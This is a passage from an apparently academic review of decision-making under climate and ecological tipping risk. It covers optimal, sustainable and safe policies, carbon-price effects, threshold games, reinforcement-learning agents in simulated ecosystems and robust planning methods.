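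### Optimal, sustainable and safe

Barfuss and colleagues judge each policy by three criteria. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. It is sustainable if every state the agent eventually visits is worth at least some minimum people consider acceptable. It is safe if the agent eventually stays in the prosperous state permanently.

A policy can pass any combination of these tests. With γ = 0.95, ρ = 0.2 and a minimum of 0.3, the risky policy is no longer optimal at a collapse probability of 0.20, but it is still sustainable because the chance of recovery gives even the degraded state a value of 0.35. It stops being sustainable at a collapse probability of about 0.25. Without recovery, the degraded state has a value of zero, so the risky policy is unsustainable at any collapse probability above zero. The cautious policy is always safe, but it is unsustainable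 if its reward is below the minimum, for instance because lower output would leave people in extreme poverty.

The risky policy can never be safe, however small δ is, because the definition of safety allows no risk at all. When Barfuss and colleagues varied every parameter evenly between 0 and 1, the three tests agreed in about 45% of cases. The most common conflict was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. Real systems are not spread evenly over the parameters, so these results don't measure how often such conflicts arise in practice.

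To place the climate in the model, they assumed that business as usual would trigger a collapse after 30 to 50 years and that recovery would take millennia. They considered discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 and cautious rewards from 0.3 to 0.7. If the collapse takes about 20 years or less, all three tests probably favour caution. If it takes about 50 years or more, optimisation probably favours the risky policy, which is then neither sustainable nor safe. The climate is therefore near the boundary between the tests agreeing and conflicting. By the break-even formula, with values drawn evenly from the same ranges, the cautious policy is optimal in about 80% of cases for a collapse time of 20 years, 60% for 30 years and 31% for 50 years.

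Farming that degrades the soil is a clearer case of conflict between the optimal policy and the safe one. With a collapse time of about 100 years and a recovery time of about 300, the risky policy is very likely to be optimal, even though it eventually ruins the land. This is because an agent that discounts the future heavily enough gives little weight to a distant collapse.

Barfuss and colleagues say that treating the climate as a single tipping element is a huge simplification. The assumption that caution carries no risk is also questionable. Suppose the cautious action also had a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse each year. With γ = 0.95, its value would fall from 0.50 to 0.42, and the break-even point for the risky policy would rise from 0.048 to 0.066. An agent that might lose the prosperous state anyway has less reason to give up rewards to protect it.

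### When the odds of collapse change unseen

The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows the collapse probability δ. Suppose the agent has correctly settled on the risky policy at δ = 0.02, and δ then jumps to 0.30 without any visible sign, perhaps because warming has brought a tipping element close to its threshold.

| Collapse probability | Risky policy, recovery 0.2 | Risky policy, no recovery | Cautious policy |
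|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The agent can't tell from its rewards that the clearly better policy has become clearly worse, because a good year still earns 1. The only difference is that a run of good years now lasts 2.3 years on average, down from 49.

If recovery is possible, the agent can learn from repeated collapses, but slowly. Suppose it initially gives the jump a 1% probability. A collapse is 15 times as likely at δ = 0.30 as at 0.02, while a good year is about 0.71 times as likely. Two good years followed by a collapse raise the probability of the jump to 7%. A second such sequence raises it to 37%, and a third to 82%. An agent choosing permanently between the two policies should switch at 69%, so it needs to see three collapses first. If each recovery takes five years on average, this takes about 19 years.

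If recovery is impossible, the agent can't use what it learns from a collapse. If it acts cautiously, it avoids the collapse but learns nothing about δ. This makes the problem harder than the relearning problems discussed earlier, where an agent could test an option and go back after a small loss.

### Does a risk of tipping always call for caution?

Economists who study fisheries found decades ago that a possible collapse can make an agent less careful.

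Suppose a fish stock x, measured as a share of its natural maximum, grows by 0.2x(1 − x) a year. Fish sell at a constant price, and money earns 4% a year. Leaving fish in the sea is profitable as long as an extra fish adds more than 0.04 fish a year to the stock's growth. The best stock is therefore where 0.2(1 − 2x) = 0.04, which is 40% of the maximum. Now add a 3% chance each year that the entire stock dies, whatever the fleet does. Fish left in the sea then have to return 7% a year to make up for the risk of losing them, so the fleet fishes the stock down further, to 32.5% of the maximum.

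The answer changes if a larger stock is less likely to collapse, because leaving fish in the sea then reduces the risk as well as allowing growth. Suppose the yearly risk is 7% minus one percentage point for every ten percentage points of stock, so that it is still 3% at a stock of 40%. The best stock is then about 63%, where the risk is below 1%.

Which effect is stronger depends on the case. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) describes a 1988 study by Reed of total collapse, which found that the best policy could be either more cautious or more aggressive than without the threat. In 2011, Polasky and co-workers considered a milder shift, after which the stock survives but grows more slowly, and found that the best policy is always more cautious. Surviving fish can still be sold, so the fleet has no motive to catch them before the shift, only a motive to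 prevent it. Later work found that heavier fishing can again be the best response if society does not mind large swings in the catch from year to year.

The case for caution about emissions depends on how much cutting them would reduce the likelihood of tipping or the harm it causes. The case is therefore weaker if tipping is inevitable and nothing can reduce its harm.

To's own model gives another reason to avoid tipping. If the stock shows hysteresis and grows much more slowly once depleted, the fishing cuts needed to restore it can cost more than the recovery is worth, so the best policy is to leave it depleted. To considers hysteresis consistent with the history of cod in the north-west Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s, recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 and has since levelled off. An agent that counts on reversing a collapse later may therefore find that doing so isn't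 worth the cost.

### What tipping adds to the price of carbon

Climate economists ask a similar question about carbon dioxide. In Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, a government chooses emissions without knowing the temperature at which the climate tips. Leaving out a term for attitudes to unknown odds, the value of its best policy before tipping is

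W₀(now) = max { u + β[(1 − h)W₀(next) + hW₁(next)] }

Here u is the immediate benefit, β is the discount factor, W₁ is the value of the best policy after tipping, and h is the hazard, or the chance of crossing the threshold before the next period. The hazard depends on how much the planet warms.

An extra tonne of emissions then does harm in two ways that a model without tipping leaves out. It raises the hazard, which adds an expected loss equal to the increase in h multiplied by the whole loss from tipping, W₀ − W₁. It may also do more harm in a tipped climate than in an untipped one, and the climate may tip even without that tonne. In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time and that the best policy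 lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Governments may also dislike acting on poorly known odds, but *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) finds that this aversion raises the best tax only slightly.

*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader estimate by combining earlier economic studies of eight tipping points in one model covering 180 countries. Its main measure is the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the main version of the model, the tipping points together raise this cost by about 25%, with about a 10% chance that they more than double it.

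Keen and colleagues criticised the study in a letter to the same journal. In their reply, Dietz and colleagues defended the modelling as informative but accepted that the estimates are "a probable lower bound". That seems right, because the model calculates national damages from rising temperatures and sea levels. It can therefore easily understate losses from drought, which caused most of the farming loss in the British AMOC study.

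The social cost of carbon measures the damage from one more tonne of emissions, so even an enormous catastrophe adds little to it if a single tonne barely changes the odds of that catastrophe. The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that tipping would make climate change only a quarter worse.

A carbon tax may not be the best tool near a threshold. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) point out in *The Economics of Tipping Points* that adjusting a price may fail to steer a system that can tip, and that limits on quantities could work better. With a tax, the government fixes the price and finds out afterwards how much people emit. If slightly higher total emissions could cause a collapse, controlling the total matters more.

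### Finding the threshold by walking towards it

The government in Lemoine and Traeger's model learns about the tipping threshold as the planet warms. If warming reaches 2°C and nothing tips, the government concludes that the threshold is higher than 2°C. Exploring in small steps like this is less safe than it sounds, because each step that doesn't cause tipping makes the next one more dangerous.

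Suppose the AMOC's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range of 1.4 to 8°C given by Armstrong McKay and colleagues' 2022 assessment. At 1.4°C, the next 0.1°C of warming has a 0.1/6.6, or 1.5%, chance of crossing it. If the planet reaches 4°C without the AMOC tipping, the threshold must lie in the remaining 4°C, so the next 0.1°C carries a risk of 0.1/4, or 2.5%. At 7°C, the risk is 10%. An agent that reaches 4°C has been lucky through 26 such steps, and has learned only that the threshold is higher than 4°C.

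These hazards imply a cost for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.1°C of warming corresponds to some 220 billion tonnes. If a collapse would cost $100 trillion in today's money, the hazard alone adds about $7 to the damage from each tonne emitted at 1.4°C of warming and about $11 at 4°C.

The rise in risk depends on the assumed distribution. If 4°C, the central estimate, is the most likely value and the probability falls linearly to zero at both ends of the range, the risk from the next 0.1°C climbs from 0.06% at 1.4°C to 4.9% at 4°C. If there is an even chance that the AMOC has no threshold in the range, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly, the risk rises only from 0.8% to 0.9%. Participants in the June 2026 workshop could not agree on whether realistic warming can tip the AMOC, so neither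 assumption is clearly wrong. The early steps appear to carry little risk under all three distributions, which tempts an agent to keep going.

### When a safe step may not have been safe

The hazards above also assume that the agent notices at once when it has crossed the threshold. Large parts of the climate respond too slowly for that. In the carbon dioxide experiment, for example, the AMOC declined over a century.

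*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) analyses an agent whose actions can push a system past a tipping threshold. Crossing the threshold has no visible effect, but from then on a catastrophe strikes with a constant probability per year. If the agent increased its risky activity long ago, survival is good evidence that the threshold still lies ahead, but survival soon after a sharp increase "conveys almost no information".

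For example, suppose the planet warms quickly from 1.4 to 2.4°C. With the even distribution, the chance that this warming crossed the threshold is 1/6.6, or 15%. Suppose also that after a crossing, a collapse that is not yet visible has the same chance of becoming visible each year, with an average delay of 50 years.

| Years since the warming, with no visible collapse | Chance that it crossed the threshold |
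|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 50 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 2.4% |

An agent that assumed instant feedback would put the chance that a collapse had already begun at zero from the first year. After ten years without a visible collapse, the chance is still about 13%, roughly eight times the risk from warming by another 0.1°C. If every collapse took exactly 50 years to become visible, 49 years without a visible collapse would provide no evidence that none had begun.

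Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, call this remaining probability the legacy of the past. They argue that most economic models implicitly fix it at an extreme value. In models of an unknown threshold with instant learning, the legacy is zero, so an agent that stops in time is safe. In models where a catastrophe strikes at a rate that depends on the current state, it is bound to happen eventually, and the agent can only delay or soften it.

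Between these extremes, a larger legacy can make the agent more or less cautious. Liski and Salanié compare two levels of the stock, which might be total emissions. The first is the level at which the agent would stop if it learned the results of each step at once. The second is the level it would aim for if it knew a catastrophe was coming. If the second level is higher, because cutting emissions would do little to reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the agent less cautious, since it can still benefit from emitting before the catastrophe. If the second level is lower, because cuts would reduce the damage, a larger legacy calls for sharper cuts at first. As years pass without a catastrophe and the legacy shrinks, the agent can ease the cuts and even resume exploring.

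The argument for carrying on regardless is valid in the model but transfers poorly to the climate. In the model, a triggered catastrophe always arrives eventually, whereas slow tipping elements may survive an overshoot if the temperature falls back quickly enough. A large legacy can therefore be a reason for urgent cuts. The climate also has many thresholds, and passing one does not remove the reasons to stay below the others.

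### Agents trained on simulated tipping

Formulas like these become unworkable when the environment has many variables, so some researchers use reinforcement learning instead.

In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) simulates an ecosystem with a fold, under conditions that worsen every year. The pressure starts at 0.19, and the healthy regime disappears at about 0.215. Once the ecosystem has collapsed, it recovers only if the pressure drops to 0.165. The agent earns rewards in proportion to the ecosystem's health and can reduce the pressure, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its effort. The total penalty for ten units of improvement is therefore ten times as large if the agent makes them all in one year as it is if the agent makes one unit a year for ten years.

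The trained program was compared with a simple rule that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. Under this rule, the ecosystem stays where it started, close to the threshold, until random disturbances push most of the 100 simulated runs across it. The rule's effort is then too weak to bring them back. The program puts in much more effort at the beginning, which moves the ecosystem further from the threshold, and it overtakes the rule in total performance after about 200 steps. Most of its runs stay above the threshold. When one does cross, the program usually responds with enough effort to restore the ecosystem, and it stops trying to do so in only three of the 100 runs.

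The rule was a weak baseline because it never responds to changing conditions, and irregularities in the learned policy suggest that better policies exist. Even so, the program learned on its own that making sacrifices early to stay farther from a threshold can be worthwhile. It also gave up on the worst cases, which resembles To's result that restoring a depleted stock may cost too much.

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues had earlier applied the method to very simplified models of the whole planet. World-Earth models combine the climate with the economy. The smaller of their two models has three variables: excess carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. The program had to keep carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. It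 could tax carbon and subsidise renewables, slow economic growth, do both or do nothing.

The program found successful paths that an earlier study, using a different mathematical method, had ruled out. It usually applied both the tax and the limit on growth at first, then dropped the limit before output fell too low. It succeeded partly by switching the tax on and off rapidly near the boundary, which has the same effect as a smaller tax that it could not choose.

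The choice of reward strongly affected which economy the program steered towards. When it was rewarded for distance from the boundaries, it always steered towards an economy run on renewables. When it earned a point for each step within the boundaries, it sometimes settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just inside them. That economy needed constant management, and the program could no longer reach the renewable one from there.

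In the larger model, with seven variables, the program at first learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60. It stayed within the limits for a while but broke the carbon limit after year 100. It took many more attempts to learn to act decades before the benefit appeared. With more training, its performance got worse again, possibly because its stored experience no longer contained enough of the crucial early years.

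Later studies have tested how far these results extend. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022) added noise and a cost for each measure to the three-variable model. Programs still learned to reach a carbon-free economy, but from some starting points the feedbacks were too strong for any program to control. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) replaced the single decision-maker with several. These decision-makers reached the renewable economy in over 90% of test runs when they shared a goal, and far less often when their goals conflicted.

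The programs in these World-Earth models learned to steer between two kinds of economy, which makes the models less relevant to climate tipping than they may appear. The limits on carbon and output are also targets chosen by people, and the three-variable model has no ice sheet or ocean current that could tip, only excess carbon that decays over time.

In *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world*, Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026) study the physics of tipping using ordinary optimisation, without learning. They apply the fold equation from the start of this account, x − x³ + m, at every point along a line, with each point influencing its neighbours. A collapse can then spread, because when m is above zero, a patch already in the upper regime can advance into the lower one, even if m is well below the threshold of 0.385. They then search for the best places to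 reduce m, given limited resources. Small local changes were enough to prevent tipping, restore the old regime or confine the collapse to part of the line, so where an agent intervenes can matter as much as how many resources it uses.

All of these methods had information about the tipping point before they had to deal with it. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen's optimiser works from the exact equation. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained and tested their program on the same simulated ecosystem, with its threshold in the same place. Strnad and colleagues' program had up to 10,000 training runs, and whenever it crossed a boundary, the run ended and a new one began.

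Nobody can collect such experience on the real planet. In the two-state model, estimating the collapse probability to within about 25% takes some 16 collapses. At δ = 0.02, that means around 800 years of risky behaviour, plus the time to recover after each collapse. A simulator can produce that many collapses in moments, but their frequency depends on the probability its designer chose. If the real threshold is nearer than the simulated one, a program trained to act early may still act too late.

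Reinforcement learning has improved considerably since these experiments, but a better algorithm would only fit the simulator more closely. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, are optimistic about the method because a program can practise on far more environments in simulation than any manager could experience. They also warn that managing systems whose dynamics shift under outside pressure remains a hard problem in both computer science and environmental science, and they do not expect reinforcement learning to overcome it easily.

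## What changes when many agents share one threshold?

The government in the previous models bore the whole cost of a collapse and got the whole benefit of avoiding one, but no real government does. The AMOC responds to total global emissions, so a country that cuts its own pays the full cost of the cuts and shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Each country may then prefer to leave the cutting to others, even if all of them would be better off cutting together. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and the standard model for it is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

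A threshold can change the game, provided the players know where it is.

### A game with a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with groups of ten people. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost €15. Players first announced non-binding pledges and then bought their chips once.

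Without the threshold, buying cheap chips is a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip returns €0.05 to its buyer and €0.50 to the group, so the buyer loses money but the group gains.

Now suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the €15 loss. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody wants to. Buying nothing is also stable if nobody else buys, because one player's 20 chips cannot reach 150. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because there are two stable outcomes and the players only have to settle on the one that is much better.

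If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, bringing the buyer's total return on a €1 expensive chip to €0.20. The same chip returns €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player gains by buying fewer, so the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

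If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip returns 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than its price only if w is below about 16. The last column of the table gives the results for ten groups in each row, taken from *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

| Threshold (chips) | Return on a €1 chip to its buyer | Return to the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
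|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | €150.50 | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0% |

Cooperation failed completely where the return to the buyer was below €1, as the theory predicts. It was less reliable than predicted for the 145–155 range, though the 40% figure represents only four of ten groups.

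Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If crossing a known threshold costs each player either €10 or €20, with equal odds, a player who withholds a chip the group needs to avoid it still loses €15 on average. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups almost always avoided a known threshold, even when they did not know how much damage crossing it would do, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

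The size of the damage affects each player's incentive to cooperate. In the game with a known threshold of 150, the group gains by reaching the threshold if falling short costs each player more than €2.50. But if the players share the cost of reaching it equally, one who buys nothing comes out ahead unless falling short costs each player more than €5.25. Between those figures, the group gains by avoiding the loss, but each player would rather buy nothing. Barrett (2012) similarly concludes in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that treaties typically achieve only modest cuts when the net benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is low.

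### Why groups miss even a known threshold

In 2008, Milinski and co-workers ran an experiment in which many groups failed to reach a threshold they knew. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. The six players in each group received €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

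A player who contributes a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €36 on average at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Cooperation clearly pays only at the 90% risk, and even there only about half the groups reached the target. Contributions rose with the risk, but most groups fell just short, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. This is the worst result for the players because they pay for protection they don't get.

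One likely reason is that these players could not announce their plans. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later experiment by Tavoni and co-workers in which pledges greatly improved the chance of success, partly because richer players could signal that they would make up for contributing less at the start.

Hurlstone and colleagues then asked whether an early warning could help a group that starts out uncertain about the threshold. They had 240 people at an Australian university play a similar game, with $40 each and two rounds of pledges. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if the group fell short of the threshold. In two versions of the game, an unexpected announcement halfway through narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

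| Threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning slightly raised contributions without making the groups safer. Once players know that the threshold is at least $84, contributing $84 gives no protection by itself, and a group has to contribute about $114 to have the same 42% chance of staying safe as before. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups per version, the rise in safety from 42% to 61% could be random. Reaching $132 guaranteed safety and required $22 per player, $2 more than reaching $120, but only two of those ten groups did so.

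### From players to governments

The theory predicted where cooperation would fail, and different groups of researchers found much the same pattern, so these experiments are good evidence about incentives. But they are poor evidence about how likely a real treaty is to succeed, because the stakes and the players are so different. Players in the Australian experiment took home about $20 on average, while governments negotiate for decades, answer to voters and industries, and differ enormously in wealth, emissions and exposure to damage.

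Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that their experiment may understate the value of warnings, because the real threshold, which they put at 1.5 to 2°C, is less uncertain than the one in the game. But those figures are negotiated targets, and the estimated range for the AMOC's threshold is far wider, at 1.4 to 8°C. To be as precise as the narrow warning, a warning about the AMOC would have to place its threshold within 10% of the central value, or between 3.6 and 4.4°C if that value is 4°C, and no current method is nearly that precise.

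Governments, unlike the players, can also change the rules of the game. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries that stay outside it. In the chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a penalty of just over €0.80 for each missing expensive chip would have a similar effect. If the others were cooperating, no player would gain by withholding a chip, even with the threshold still uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend linking climate agreements to trade for this reason. Such a penalty works only if countries are willing to impose it on each other.

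Wagener and de Zeeuw find that cooperation among only some countries can reverse tipping, but that this is harder to achieve than preventing it. A system that could physically recover may therefore stay in the worse regime because the countries cannot agree to restore it.

### When the other agents are learning too

The theory so far assumes that players work out their best choice. If they learn from experience instead, each learner is part of the others' changing environment. A country's chance of suffering a collapse can rise because its neighbours have learned to emit more, even though the physics has not changed. The neighbours may have learned this in response to the country's own behaviour, which makes the change harder to anticipate than one from outside.

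*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), by Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, extends the earlier two-state model, with its prosperous and degraded environments, to many actors. Each can cooperate, at some loss to itself, or defect, which makes a collapse more likely. The team also studied actor–critic learners, which estimate how good their situation is and shift towards actions that turn out better than expected, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020).

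In a simplified version with ten actors, each cooperator gives up 1 a year and provides 0.2 to every actor, itself included. Each actor therefore earns 1 if all cooperate, while a lone defector earns 1.8. Each defector adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a permanent collapse, after which every actor loses a fixed amount each year.

| Planning horizon | Full cooperation is stable if the yearly loss exceeds | Cooperating is best whatever the others do if the loss exceeds |
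|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 years | 0 | 6.8 |

If the loss is below the first figure, the actors are in a "tragedy" and defect even when everyone else cooperates. Between the two figures, they face a coordination game. Above the second, each actor does best by cooperating, which is the "comedy" of the title. With a 100-year horizon, cooperation is stable even if a collapse only reduces income to zero.

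If the environment recovers after ten years on average, even an actor patient enough to weigh all future years equally will defect from a cooperating group unless the loss from a collapse exceeds about 2.6 a year. Barfuss's dissertation, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, also identifies conditions under which agents prefer suffering a collapse together to cooperating in a prosperous environment.

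When more actors share a threshold, each has less effect on the risk, so cooperation is stable only if collapse would cause a larger loss. If the same total benefits and risks are divided among 100 actors instead of ten, the loss needed at a 20-year horizon rises from about 1 to 23. Barfuss and colleagues therefore find a critical impact of collapse per actor.

A high risk of collapse can also make actors less patient, and cooperation depends on patience. If nine of the ten actors defect, the tenth faces an 18% yearly chance of collapse even if it cooperates. With a 20-year planning horizon, it can then expect to benefit from the equivalent of only about four and a half prosperous years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that a greater risk of human extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to reduce the risk. The argument applies less strongly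 to climate tipping points, which would not generally cause human extinction.

However, Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024), in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, find that a tipping element can make cooperation self-enforcing without direct dealings between the actors, though under other conditions it makes cooperation harder.

### A race between learners and their environment

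Even if cooperation is stable once established, the environment may collapse before agents learn to cooperate. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, September 2026) examines this possibility. Its agents use Q-learning: each keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agents do not observe the state of the shared resource.

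Let n be the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant), and x the average probability that an agent cooperates. After each round of learning, n changes by

n(1 − n)(3x − 1)/ε

The resource grows when x is above one third, and the timescale ε sets how slowly it responds. If n is 0.5 and x is 0.2, the resource loses 0.01 in a round when ε is 10. When ε is 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 1, which is more than the 0.5 that remains, so the resource is gone before the agents have learned anything.

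Wang and colleagues tested four timescales, starting each time with little cooperation. In one version of their model, cooperation is the better choice when the resource is abundant, and defection is better when it is scarce. The resource ran out at timescales of 0.1, 2 and 5, and cooperation stayed low. At 10, the agents learned to cooperate soon enough for the resource to recover almost fully. These results come from equations for a large population, which closely matched simulations of 1,000 agents in the cases the team compared.

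In the opposite version, scarcity makes cooperation more beneficial. The resource ran out only at a timescale of 0.1, and cooperation rose afterwards, when it could no longer help. This result depends on assuming that the resource can never regrow once it reaches zero, which is reasonable for an extinct fish stock but not for one that a few surviving fish could rebuild.

A 2025 model applies a similar race to the climate. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points*, divide people into those who cut emissions and those who don't. The share who do, x, changes according to

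dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[f(T) − c + s(2x − 1)]

Here κ is the social learning rate, f(T) is the cost people expect from warming of T, c is the net cost of cutting emissions and s is the strength of social norms, which favour whatever the majority does. The share starts at 5% in 2017. If the bracket stays at 1, the share takes 294 years to reach 50% at κ = 0.01 and 29 years at κ = 0.1.

The model's climate component releases extra carbon once warming approaches a critical temperature, set at 2 or 3°C. Fast enough learning prevented this tipping. Across the learning rates and carbon releases tested, the date of tipping varied by around 120 years for the lower critical temperature and 60 years for the higher one. The cost of cutting emissions and the strength of norms had little effect when norms were weak. Faster learning always lowered peak warming, but tipping added the most warming at an intermediate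 learning rate, so the added warming alone would be a misleading measure of success.

With strong norms, the climate tipping point can trigger a social one. If hardly anyone cuts emissions, the norms discourage others from starting until f(T) − c exceeds s, where c is the net cost of cutting emissions. In the model, f(T) can't exceed 5, so with s at 3, sudden warming can start a general shift to lower emissions only if c is below 2, and that shift starts after the climate has already tipped.

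Learners can act earlier if they look ahead. *Anticipation-induced social tipping* (Müller, Heitzig and colleagues, 2020) models people who project the current trend in pollution into the future and respond if the projection crosses a limit. Suppose pollution is at 0.3 of its maximum, the limit is 0.6 and everyone pollutes. People then have to look at least 21 years ahead to foresee the crossing if pollution lasts about 50 years in the air, and 43 years ahead if it lasts 100. In the model, long anticipation could keep the environment clean for a long time, whereas without anticipation pollution settled near the limit.

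### What the ratio of speeds leaves out

In all three models, the outcome depends heavily on how fast agents learn, or how far ahead they look, compared with how fast the environment changes. A slow environment is not always safer, however. In Wang and colleagues' model, the resource starts to decline as soon as too few agents cooperate, and the decline immediately changes their rewards. But where losses appear only long after a threshold is crossed, as with ice sheets, agents that learn only from rewards get no signal in time to change their behavior. Institutions add their own delay between learning and acting.

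None of these models shows how fast real societies learn. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues vary κ from 0 to 0.2 a year and present their model as a way to explore hypotheses, not as a forecast. They also assume that everyone mixes equally and chooses between only two options. More detailed simulations of many learning agents can take a lot of computing power and be hard to interpret, according to *Collective cooperative intelligence*.

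The single shared threshold is a simplification. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) note in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that real systems respond to several pressures at once, so the boundary is a line or surface rather than a point. For instance, clearing the Amazon lowers the amount of warming the forest can survive. South American governments have most control over the clearing, while most of the warming comes from emissions elsewhere. Each side's safe limit therefore depends on what the other does, and neither can locate its limit through better climate science alone.

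## Which ways of deciding hold up when the threshold and its timing are unknown?

A government or water authority that distrusts every estimate of the chance of tipping still has to decide what to build and how to run it. It can choose a robust option, meaning one that performs acceptably under a wide range of conditions, a policy that is best under the worst dynamics it considers possible, or a plan that changes in response to new observations. These approaches can overlap. Herman and colleagues point out that a plan that responds to new observations can also be robust.

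### Options that rarely fail

Robust decision making starts from the available options instead of a forecast. The analyst simulates each option in many possible futures and identifies the conditions in which it fails, then improves the options and tests them again. The goal is an option that rarely fails, even if another would do better in the most likely future.

Suppose the dam operator tests three release rules in nine futures, with refill probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. As before, a generous release earns 1 if the reservoir refills and 0 otherwise, while holding water back always earns 0.6.

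| Rule | Futures earning at least 0.45 a year | Futures earning at least 0.65 a year | Yearly loss if the region stays wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release generously | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 |
| Alternate between the two | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0.1 |
| Always hold water back | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.2 |

Holding back never fails if the operator needs 0.45 a year, but it always fails if the operator needs 0.65. The result depends on what counts as acceptable, so people have to decide that before the computer can rank the options.

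Counting futures also reintroduces probabilities, because it gives each future the same weight. Herman and colleagues note that analysts usually either sample futures evenly or treat a set of climate projections as if it were a probability distribution. The search for failures depends less on these weights. A generous release earns less than 0.45 in every future where the refill probability is below 0.45, however likely those futures are.

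### Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of them. The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

Here U(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that the analyst considers possible after action a in state s. The computer starts with a guess for the value of every state. For each action, it finds the probabilities in the set that give the lowest value, then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest. It repeats the calculation with the new values until they stop changing.

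In the earlier two-state model, suppose that collapse is permanent, the agent looks 20 years ahead, and the yearly collapse probability under the risky action is between 0.01 and 0.10. At 0.10, the risky policy is worth 0.31, so the agent chooses the cautious policy, which is worth 0.50. If the true probability is 0.01, the risky policy is worth 0.83, and the agent gives up 40% of that value by being cautious.

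The choice depends only on the upper end of the range. If the upper end is 0.04, the risky policy is worth at least 0.55 and the agent takes the risk. If it is 0.05, the guaranteed value falls to 0.49 and the agent avoids the risk. The method protects an agent that doesn't know the odds, but it requires a limit on how bad they can be, and no such limit is available for the AMOC.

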